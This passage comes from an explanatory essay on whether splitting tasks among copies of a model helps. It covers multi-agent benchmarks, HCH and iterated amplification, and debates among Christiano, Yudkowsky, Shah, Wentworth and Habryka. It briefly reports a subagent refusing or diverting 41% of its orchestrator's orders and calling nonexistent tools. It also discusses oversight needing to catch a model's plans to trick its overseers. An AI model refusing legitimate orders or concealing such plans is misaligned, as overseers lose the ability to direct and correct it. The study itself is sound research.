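| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% → 55.3% | 80.0% → 25.3% | 91.3% → 10.7% |

With a small open model included, 13 combinations passed the basic checks that the team was working properly. The team did worse in 12 and tied in one, GPT-5-nano with the airline. The 45% rule correctly predicted a loss in all ten combinations that were clearly above the threshold, but a rule that a single agent always wins would have predicted those losses too. In the two combinations clearly below the threshold, where the 45% rule predicts a gain, the team lost 13 and 22 points.

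About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi therefore removed the token limit for the three combinations at or below 45%. The Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team then matched the single agent in telecom, using 5.5 times as many tokens. The GPT-5-nano team still scored 10 points below the single agent in telecom and still tied with it in the airline domain.

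To find out whether the extra planning or the division of labour caused the team's lower scores, they also built a single agent that followed the same planning and review steps in one context, with the same budget as the team. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in telecom, this agent scored 36%, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. With GPT-5-nano, the scores were 27%, 33% and 19%, in the same order. The planning steps did no clear harm by themselves, and most of the loss came from dividing them among several agents.

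Much of that loss may be specific to this team, though. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database agent's tools. Only a quarter of its orders to change something went through exactly as written. The database agent refused or diverted 41% of the orders, and some named a tool that didn't exist. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share that went through to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment this way. A better-designed team would probably have lost less, and might have beaten the single agent in some cases.

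It is also unclear whether the loss grows with model strength. In five of the six comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same company, the larger model lost more, both in absolute terms and as a share of its single-agent score. The token limits may explain part of this. Gemini 3 Flash used few tokens when it worked alone, so its team got a small budget and often ran out.

Yang and Shi's main analysis avoids the problem that noise alone makes gains look smaller where baselines are higher. They prove that if a share λ of the variation in measured baselines is real and the rest is noise, a true slope β will appear as

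λ × β − (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.8, a gain that doesn't depend on strength would seem to fall by 2 points for every 10 points of baseline accuracy. They therefore measured each model's strength by its scores with the other two companies. On this measure, the gain fell by 4.1 points for every 10 points of strength, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.1 to a rise of 6.8, which is too wide to show whether the gain shrinks or grows with strength.

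The choice of model to simulate the customer also mattered. When GPT-4.1 played the airline's customer, the GPT-5-nano team beat the single agent by 10 points. This was the only clear gain in the study, and it may be due to chance because it is one result among many. Scores could shift again with real customers, who tend to be less cooperative than simulated ones.

Customer service is poorly suited to splitting. The customer reveals information a little at a time, so the orchestrator can't plan the parts in advance, and everything has to go through the one agent talking to the customer. Finance Agent, where splitting worked best, had neither problem.

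### What developers' own figures can show

AI companies are well placed to settle some of this, because they can give a model the same tasks with and without subagents (helpers that the main agent calls for parts of a job) and repeat the test with every new generation. Yang and Shi mention a 2025 report by Anthropic as an example of large gains from using several agents, which used many times as many tokens as a single agent. Such a result can show that a team is worth paying for, but showing how the gain changes with model strength requires testing at least two generations on the same tasks.

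Even a series of such figures would need careful interpretation. Besides the problems of ceilings and unequal computation, a gain that rose from one model to the next might come from training in how to delegate. Companies that expect their customers to use subagents have good reason to train their models this way, and the recursive language models trained on practice tasks show how much it can help. The software that passes messages between agents also changes with each release, so a useful comparison would run the old and new models in the same software.

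## Whether the strength of one node limits the whole amplified system

In HCH, the person who splits a question has the same ability as the people who answer its parts, so nobody stronger is available when a good split is hard to find. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can still do much more than any of its members could alone.

Let N be the smallest number of nodes of a given strength that can reliably do a task, working together in the best possible way. The hard-cap position is that N is infinite for some tasks a stronger node could do, because those tasks depend on an idea that no weak node can grasp. The threshold position is that once nodes reach a certain strength, N is finite for every solvable task, though it may be large. Below that strength, some solvable tasks remain out of reach however many nodes there are. The rising-cost position is that there is no minimum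 strength, and N stays finite but grows, perhaps enormously, as the nodes get weaker.

Suppose a task requires calculus and the nodes are people who know only arithmetic. If the strength of each node puts a hard cap on the whole system, even a billion of them may fail. If nodes only need to meet a threshold, they succeed as long as each can learn and pass on a small piece. If weaker nodes only increase the number of people needed, a far larger group of much slower learners would succeed too.

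Nobody disputes that the size of the trained model sets another limit. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate the team, and a model that is too small can't learn to do everything the team can. Christiano points out that a version of HCH built from a trained predictor can't be more capable than that predictor. The disagreement is about what the team itself can do.

### The case for a threshold

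Computers have a threshold of this kind. A machine that can follow a few simple rules and has unlimited memory can run any program that any other computer can run, only more slowly. A person with enough time and paper can do the same. If a task needs only computation, and someone has already written the program, more intelligent nodes save time but aren't necessary.

Amplification also has to work when nobody has written the program. Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, gives the example of a system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each dissolves in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and system together can be very slow. Christiano imagines a system that answers in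 one second and a person who has a day to use it, enough for 86,400 calls in a row.

He calls a stronger system reachable if a chain of such steps leads to it, in which each new model is no better than the team before it. An obstruction is a division of all possible systems into a lower and an upper group, where amplifying a member of the lower group never produces anything as good as a member of the upper group. In these terms, a hard cap is an obstruction that no method of amplification can remove.

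Christiano's idea of universality describes what a team would need to avoid being outsmarted. Suppose an observer learns that the team's estimate of some quantity is 10 and a computation's estimate is 20. The team is better informed than the computation, from that observer's point of view, if the observer would then expect about 10 and would likewise side with the team on every other quantity. A universal team is better informed than any computation it has to deal with, while being only slightly more powerful than that computation.

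A universal team would know what a model has learned, which takes more than running the model's computation step by step. For example, an image classifier may have learned that a certain curve usually appears in pictures of dogs, and a team could work through all its arithmetic without noticing this. This matters for safety because people who oversee a model need all the information the model has, including any plan to trick them. Christiano hoped that large enough teams of people could be universal, but this is a conjecture, and his definition of universality is provisional.

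Someone also asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people and uses 3 million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to material instead of copying it, though he said most people were less optimistic. The questioner replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

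Training could make very large trees practical. In each round, a person consults the current model, which stands in for the whole tree below, so every round adds a level. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, notes that 99 rounds of perfect imitation would correspond to a tree of about 10³⁰ people if each consulted two others. He guessed that imperfect imitation might require a hundred times as many rounds. His guess assumes that later rounds can make up for earlier errors. If each round permanently lost 1% of the system's remaining accuracy, only 37% of the original accuracy would remain after 99 rounds.

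### Why amplification can't work from any start

In a comment on Christiano's post, Shah considers what would follow if amplification could efficiently improve any system, however weak. Developers could take a neural network with random weights, which outputs noise, and amplify it repeatedly until it could do anything, without training data or human knowledge. Since this is absurd, the strength has to come from somewhere. In Christiano's scheme, it comes from the person, who answers without help in the first round, so the first model can be completely empty.

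This argument rules out the purest form of the rising-cost position. Random output is useful only if something else can recognise the good parts. With a perfect proof checker, random typing would eventually produce any proof, but a proof just 1,000 binary digits long could take around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, and only the checker would distinguish good output from bad. So even if cost is the main obstacle, the nodes need some minimum ability, and the rising-cost position becomes a threshold position with a very low threshold.

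Near a threshold, the computation needed can also become so large that it hardly matters which position is correct. When wrong answers all agree, the voting method from the million-step puzzle works at any accuracy above 50%, but at 51% it needs about 21,000 votes per move, so a developer would call a 51% solver useless.

Shah's argument doesn't help determine whether there is a hard cap, because people may be well above the minimum and still be unable to exceed a certain level together.

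### Ideas that no single node can hold

Christiano describes what may be the hardest case for his own scheme. People who have never encountered calculus, and who work for one day each, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The obvious approaches require at least one of them to understand the theory, which may be impossible in a day. If it is, the team has to write correct sentences about a theory that none of its members understands.

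Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection in a 2018 critique, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published with Christiano's replies. He imagined agents that start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their single day. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for an engineer to use it. The agents could invent it by blindly operating a computer that runs a smarter program, but then the program would be doing the thinking.

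Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He expected that even people who work only briefly would eventually reach good enough answers. In a later discussion of calculus, he argued that if people can write an idea down formally, they can also divide it among many nodes, and that intuition then only makes the work faster. For example, each person could be responsible for one condition that a theory has to satisfy.

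A critic in that discussion doubted that a scientist's working knowledge can be compressed so far. A new scientist might spend a week absorbing the earlier work and then have to leave before adding anything. Progress therefore depends on how long each node can work. If catching up takes two days, people who work for a week have five days left to add something new. People who work for one day never get that far, and hiring more of them doesn't help unless they can also divide the reading. For language models, the corresponding limit is the context window.

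So the hard cap depends on whether the work has a part that is too large for one node and that nobody can divide. Christiano and Yudkowsky both saw this as the point in dispute. Christiano wanted to settle it by experiment, but he thought inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Today's models are strong enough for much harder tests, but their training data also covers calculus and Hessian-free optimization. To test Yudkowsky's example, researchers would need to remove these ideas from the training text and still produce a capable model.

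Yudkowsky also argued that a successful team might have no way to check whether it was improving. A network might play better Go when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training a second network to imitate the longer run, and repeating this, won't raise the level of play beyond that point, because the only guide to which moves are good is the network's own evaluation. AlphaGo, the program Christiano had offered as a model of amplification, could keep improving because the rules of Go determine who won.

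He was also concerned about safety. If a team understands something that none of its members understands, the members' good intentions may not control what the team does. For example, a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters can produce fluent Chinese without understanding it, so he can't use it to order the meal he wants. Christiano replied that harmful behaviour comes from specific kinds of optimisation within a system, and that he hoped to build teams without them. He agreed that the approach fails if teams can become more capable only through such optimisation. A team could therefore pass the capability threshold and still be useless for Christiano's purpose.

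### Doubts from human organisations

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, bases his doubts on how badly groups of people usually work together. Some problems can clearly be divided, such as manufacturing, which production lines divide, and the supply of interchangeable goods, which competitive markets divide. He is also fairly optimistic about dividing mathematics. But he expects many problems that involve the real world to be hard to divide, and thinks aligning AI may be one of them.

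Wei Dai, a long-time participant in these debates, objected that most trouble in organisations comes from people wanting different things. Copies of one person would share their goals and wouldn't compete for credit. They could also devote nearly all their effort to coordination, which no company could do.

Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly did share a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Much of the difficulty is that people don't know how much their requests burden others. Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic where the housemates trusted each other but still spent hours every week negotiating what each was allowed to do. They solved this by charging everyone a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

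Wentworth also worries about persuasive mistakes. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong but so compelling that everyone chooses it over sound answers and passes it on. In a tree with 1,000 people at the bottom, at least one such answer would appear and reach the top about 63% of the time, and a larger tree would fail more often. One remedy is to let nodes run experiments, since a compelling theory may still predict the wrong result. Another is to have more nodes check each answer, although copies of the same person may all find the same mistake convincing.

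These arguments are good reasons to expect high costs and poor results from badly organised teams. They are weaker evidence for a hard limit on what a team can do, because nobody has observed an organisation of identical people with almost unlimited labour.

### A split has to exist and someone has to find it

Rafael Harth, who has tried to formalise these ideas, separates two claims. The weaker claim is that every correct answer has a tree of simpler statements supporting it, and that a person can check each statement at the bottom. This would be enough for an idealised form of debate between two AI systems, because a debater who already knows the answer can present the tree. HCH requires the stronger claim that its members can also find the tree themselves.

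Harth doubted that they could. People get better at dividing problems as they learn a subject, and they invent new concepts along the way. A member of HCH starts from scratch with every question, so any progress can only be carried over in written messages.

Shah was less pessimistic, because a tree of 10³⁰ people could try a huge number of splits by brute force. Whether this is enough depends on how early the nodes can recognise a good split. Suppose a problem needs ten good choices in a row, each from 1,000 possibilities. If a node can tell after each choice whether it was right, the tree needs at most 10,000 attempts. If a node can recognise only a complete solution, the tree may need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, attempts, which would occupy everyone in it. If a node can't recognise even a complete solution, brute force won't work however many attempts the tree makes.

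### What the direct trials could show

A few groups have tried to test the idea directly. The nonprofit Ought ran relays in which programmers each worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes, seeing only what the people before them had left. The relays tested how well people can take over unfinished work, but they used a single chain of different people instead of HCH's tree of identical ones.

Ought also talked about the much harder goal of having people with little time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read. Shah didn't expect a small group to manage this even if amplification works, because he thought it would need far larger trees. A failure would therefore have shown little, but a success would have been strong evidence against a low cap. Ought had discussed automating the splits and reusing stored answers to make larger trees possible.

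In 2021, EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. One task was evaluating nested expressions such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. Another used functions that were each defined by two calls to a simpler function, so the work roughly doubled with every level. The table shows accuracy with and without decomposition.

| Levels | Nested, direct | Nested, written steps | Branched, direct | Branched, separate calls |
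|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

On the nested task, GPT-3 wrote all its steps in one context, so the gain is an early example of chain-of-thought. Adding blank tokens to the direct prompt, so the model had as much text to process, didn't help. The branched task used separate calls, but GPT-3 also wrote out its arithmetic within them, so part of the gain there probably came from the written steps.

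Both gains shrank as the problems got deeper because GPT-3 got more of the steps wrong. On the nested task, the share of incorrect steps rose from 34% with one level to 80% with three. GPT-3 also had worked examples of how to split the problems. On multiple-choice word problems, where the steps were harder and less uniform, worked solutions barely helped. GPT-3 got 22.5% right at best, compared with 20% for guessing. The trial shows the limits of a weak node, but it didn't test whether voting on every step would have raised them.

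*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought later applied the idea to questions about scientific papers, using text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3. People looked at where the system failed, split the failing step further or changed its prompt, and tried again. The system went from correctly describing the placebo in 25% of medical trials to 65%, and its accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%.

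The test sets were small, with only 20 papers for the placebo descriptions. The starting system was already a short pipeline that picked one paragraph and answered from it. A baseline closer to a single call, which put as much of the paper as possible into one prompt, scored 30%, so the gain over it was 35 points.

Most of the improvement came from making better use of long papers. To find out whether a trial had used a placebo, Reppert and colleagues built one procedure that imitated how a careful reader reasons about the groups in a trial, and another that asked about every paragraph. Nearly all of the gain came from asking about every paragraph, and a plain keyword search did almost as well (94% against 98%). People designed the decompositions while looking at the correct answers, so the experiment shows that weak nodes can do more with outside help, but not what they could do alone.

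### A shrinking gain doesn't prove a cap

Even if iterated amplification worked perfectly, the gain from decomposition on old tasks would vanish as models improved. A vanishing gain in comparisons between weaker and stronger models therefore doesn't by itself show that a team can never get far beyond one strong node.

Suppose a model can do tasks of up to four steps in a single call, a team of its copies can always do tasks twice as long as one copy can, and the next model learns in training to do everything the team can do.

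| Round | Single call manages | Team manages | Gain on 8-step tasks | Gain on 64-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 steps | 8 steps | +100 points | 0 |
| 1 | 8 steps | 16 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 steps | 32 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 32 steps | 64 steps | 0 | +100 points |
| 4 | 64 steps | 128 steps | 0 | 0 |

On 8-step tasks, the team appears to add nothing from the first round on, because training has already given a single call the team's advantage. The results on these tasks would be the same if a hard cap stopped the team at 32 steps. A cap would show up only if the team repeatedly failed to do better on tasks that are slightly too hard for a single call. Most comparisons between models use one fixed benchmark, so they can't distinguish a capped team from one whose advantage a single call has learned.

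Ordinary training can also build the gains from decomposition into a single model. The Qwen3 models in *D-CORE* learned to plan subtasks within their own reasoning, which had previously required something outside the model to split the task. But they learned from known correct tool calls, just as DeepSeek-R1 learned from mathematics problems with known answers. Both had an outside standard of correctness, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. These results therefore don't show that a decomposed system can keep improving when nobody outside it knows the right answers.

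A negative gain doesn't prove there is a cap either. If a task fits into one node, a team can always give the whole task to one member, so a well-organised team should never do worse than a single node. When GPT-5.1 lost accuracy by answering subquestions separately, the experiment had forced it to split every question. The loss shows that splitting was bad for those questions, and that a good splitter must also leave a task whole when splitting would hurt.

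### A large gain doesn't refute a cap

When weak nodes succeed at a task that something else divided for them, their success doesn't rule out a hard cap on the whole system. GPT-4.1 mini completed over a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, but its prompt contained the strategy. The half-billion-parameter model that nearly matched Claude Fable at editing scenes relied on a host program that did most of the work. In both systems, some of the knowledge of how to divide the task came from outside the nodes. A result would be evidence against a hard cap only if the nodes found the split themselves, on a task that no single node of that strength could do however long it worked.

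Recursive language models come closer, because the model decides how to divide its input. GPT-5 gained more from recursion than Qwen3-Coder on the hardest lists, and deeper recursion helped only GPT-5. There seems to be a threshold of coding skill below which extra nodes mostly add errors. But a little training made the much smaller Qwen3-8B better at recursion, so the threshold seems to apply to a particular skill that models can learn. The results also aren't evidence for or against the claim that nodes above the threshold can do anything, because sorting a long list is tedious but every step is easy to understand.

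### Which limits more nodes can repair

A node's strength has at least three components: its knowledge, how reliably it completes a step, and how well it divides a task. Adding nodes affects each of them differently.

Copies of a model have learned the same facts. More calls may bring out a fact that the model recalls only sometimes, and they can work out consequences of what it knows, but they can't discover the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The system needs documents, search or laboratory access to get facts the model lacks. More calls may also fail to bring out a skill. A doctor who recognises a disease in an image at a glance may be unable to explain how, and a question about one small part of the image may not trigger that skill. Christiano accepts that amplification can lose such abilities and have to relearn them from data, which he considers tolerable if the system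 would eventually learn equally good ways of using the data.

Unreliable steps are the easiest limit to fix, because several copies of a node can attempt the same step and vote on the answer. Voting doesn't help when the copies all make the same mistake, as copies of o4-mini did with long rows of checkers. Describing the step differently or using a different model may then help more than adding votes.

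Adding nodes can improve how a task is split if they propose many plans and there is a way to tell which plans are good. Tests can do this for a program, and a proof checker for mathematics. For a business strategy or a theory of ethics, the only judges may be other nodes with the same blind spots. The three positions differ most on whether good plans can be recognised in such cases. Those who believe in a threshold expect people or strong models to recognise progress well enough for the search to continue, while those who believe in a hard cap expect some good splits to look no better than bad ones to anyone who doesn't already understand the subject.

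### The 2023 disagreement about where AI was heading

Even if amplification has no cap, developers may prefer to train one model to do the whole task. Reppert and colleagues predicted that without good tools for building decomposed systems, training on outcomes would eventually outperform those systems by a wide margin.

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about this in 2023 in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Christiano had written that for a given level of capability, AI is safer if it relies more on agents built from readable steps and less on larger models. Habryka replied that splitting tasks among separate processes improved performance on almost nothing. He expected developers to rely on end-to-end reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the result of a whole task, and expected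 models to do more of their planning internally.

Christiano expected widening gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers with chain-of-thought and its answers with tools. He thought end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference, probably smaller than the training from human feedback that was then common. He was less sure about more complex decompositions, unless context length turned out to be a serious limitation. He later gave a 50% chance that separate calls with limited context would clearly help about as much as chain-of-thought.

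Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as an example of useful decomposition, since the agent performed worse when parts of the surrounding program were removed. Habryka agreed that it was a good example, but he suspected that people built such programs mainly because they couldn't train the underlying models themselves, and that OpenAI would use a lot of reinforcement learning and only a little surrounding software.

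Reasoning models have mostly borne out Habryka's prediction about training. Reinforcement learning on final answers added more than 60 points to the mathematics competition score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 trained purely by reinforcement learning. Habryka also expected the steps to disappear into the model, but they didn't. R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought as it improved, and in 2026 GPT-5.4 still scored 22 points higher on four-hop questions with written steps than without. Christiano was right about that gap. The evidence is mixed on whether the written steps reflect how a model reaches its answers.

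Separate calls often lower the scores of strong models on short questions and in customer service, which supports Habryka. But they help a great deal with very long inputs, where Christiano had said that context length might make the difference. Recent systems also combine the two approaches. For example, training led the best recursive model from November 2026 to split tasks more often.

Both men expected that, with training, models would stop needing decomposition on tasks of a fixed difficulty. Christiano wrote that models would learn to answer such questions in one go, while working in steps would keep getting more valuable on harder ones. A later comment in the thread argued that models need visible reasoning only at the limit of their ability. If so, the two men disagreed mostly about what happens at that limit, where there is still the least evidence.

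### From model nodes to human ones

Some of the findings about models should apply to people too. Errors compound along a chain whether people or models make them. A person also lacks whatever the previous person forgot to write down, and can waste a day on a badly chosen subquestion. In HCH, the nodes are copies of one person and share blind spots as copies of a model do, so voting among them would be less useful than voting among different people.

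The measured gains don't carry over to HCH, though. Many of the losses came from invalid code, unreadable output or overflowing contexts, and people would rarely fail in these ways. Models know far more facts than any one person, so the limit on knowledge would be tighter for human nodes. But a person can learn something new during the day, notice that a question makes no sense and ask what it was for, whereas most of the pipelines gave their solvers no way to ask. We can't use a plot of the gain against model strength to predict how HCH would perform, because nobody knows where on that plot a person with one day would belong.

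In 2019, Christiano thought researchers could learn most by studying teams of people. He was particularly interested in ideas slightly too complicated for any one member to understand. Models now make larger teams much cheaper to test, and their developers can control what each node has learned. Researchers could train a model on data that excludes calculus, check that a single copy can't work calculus out in one context, and then test whether a thousand copies working together can.
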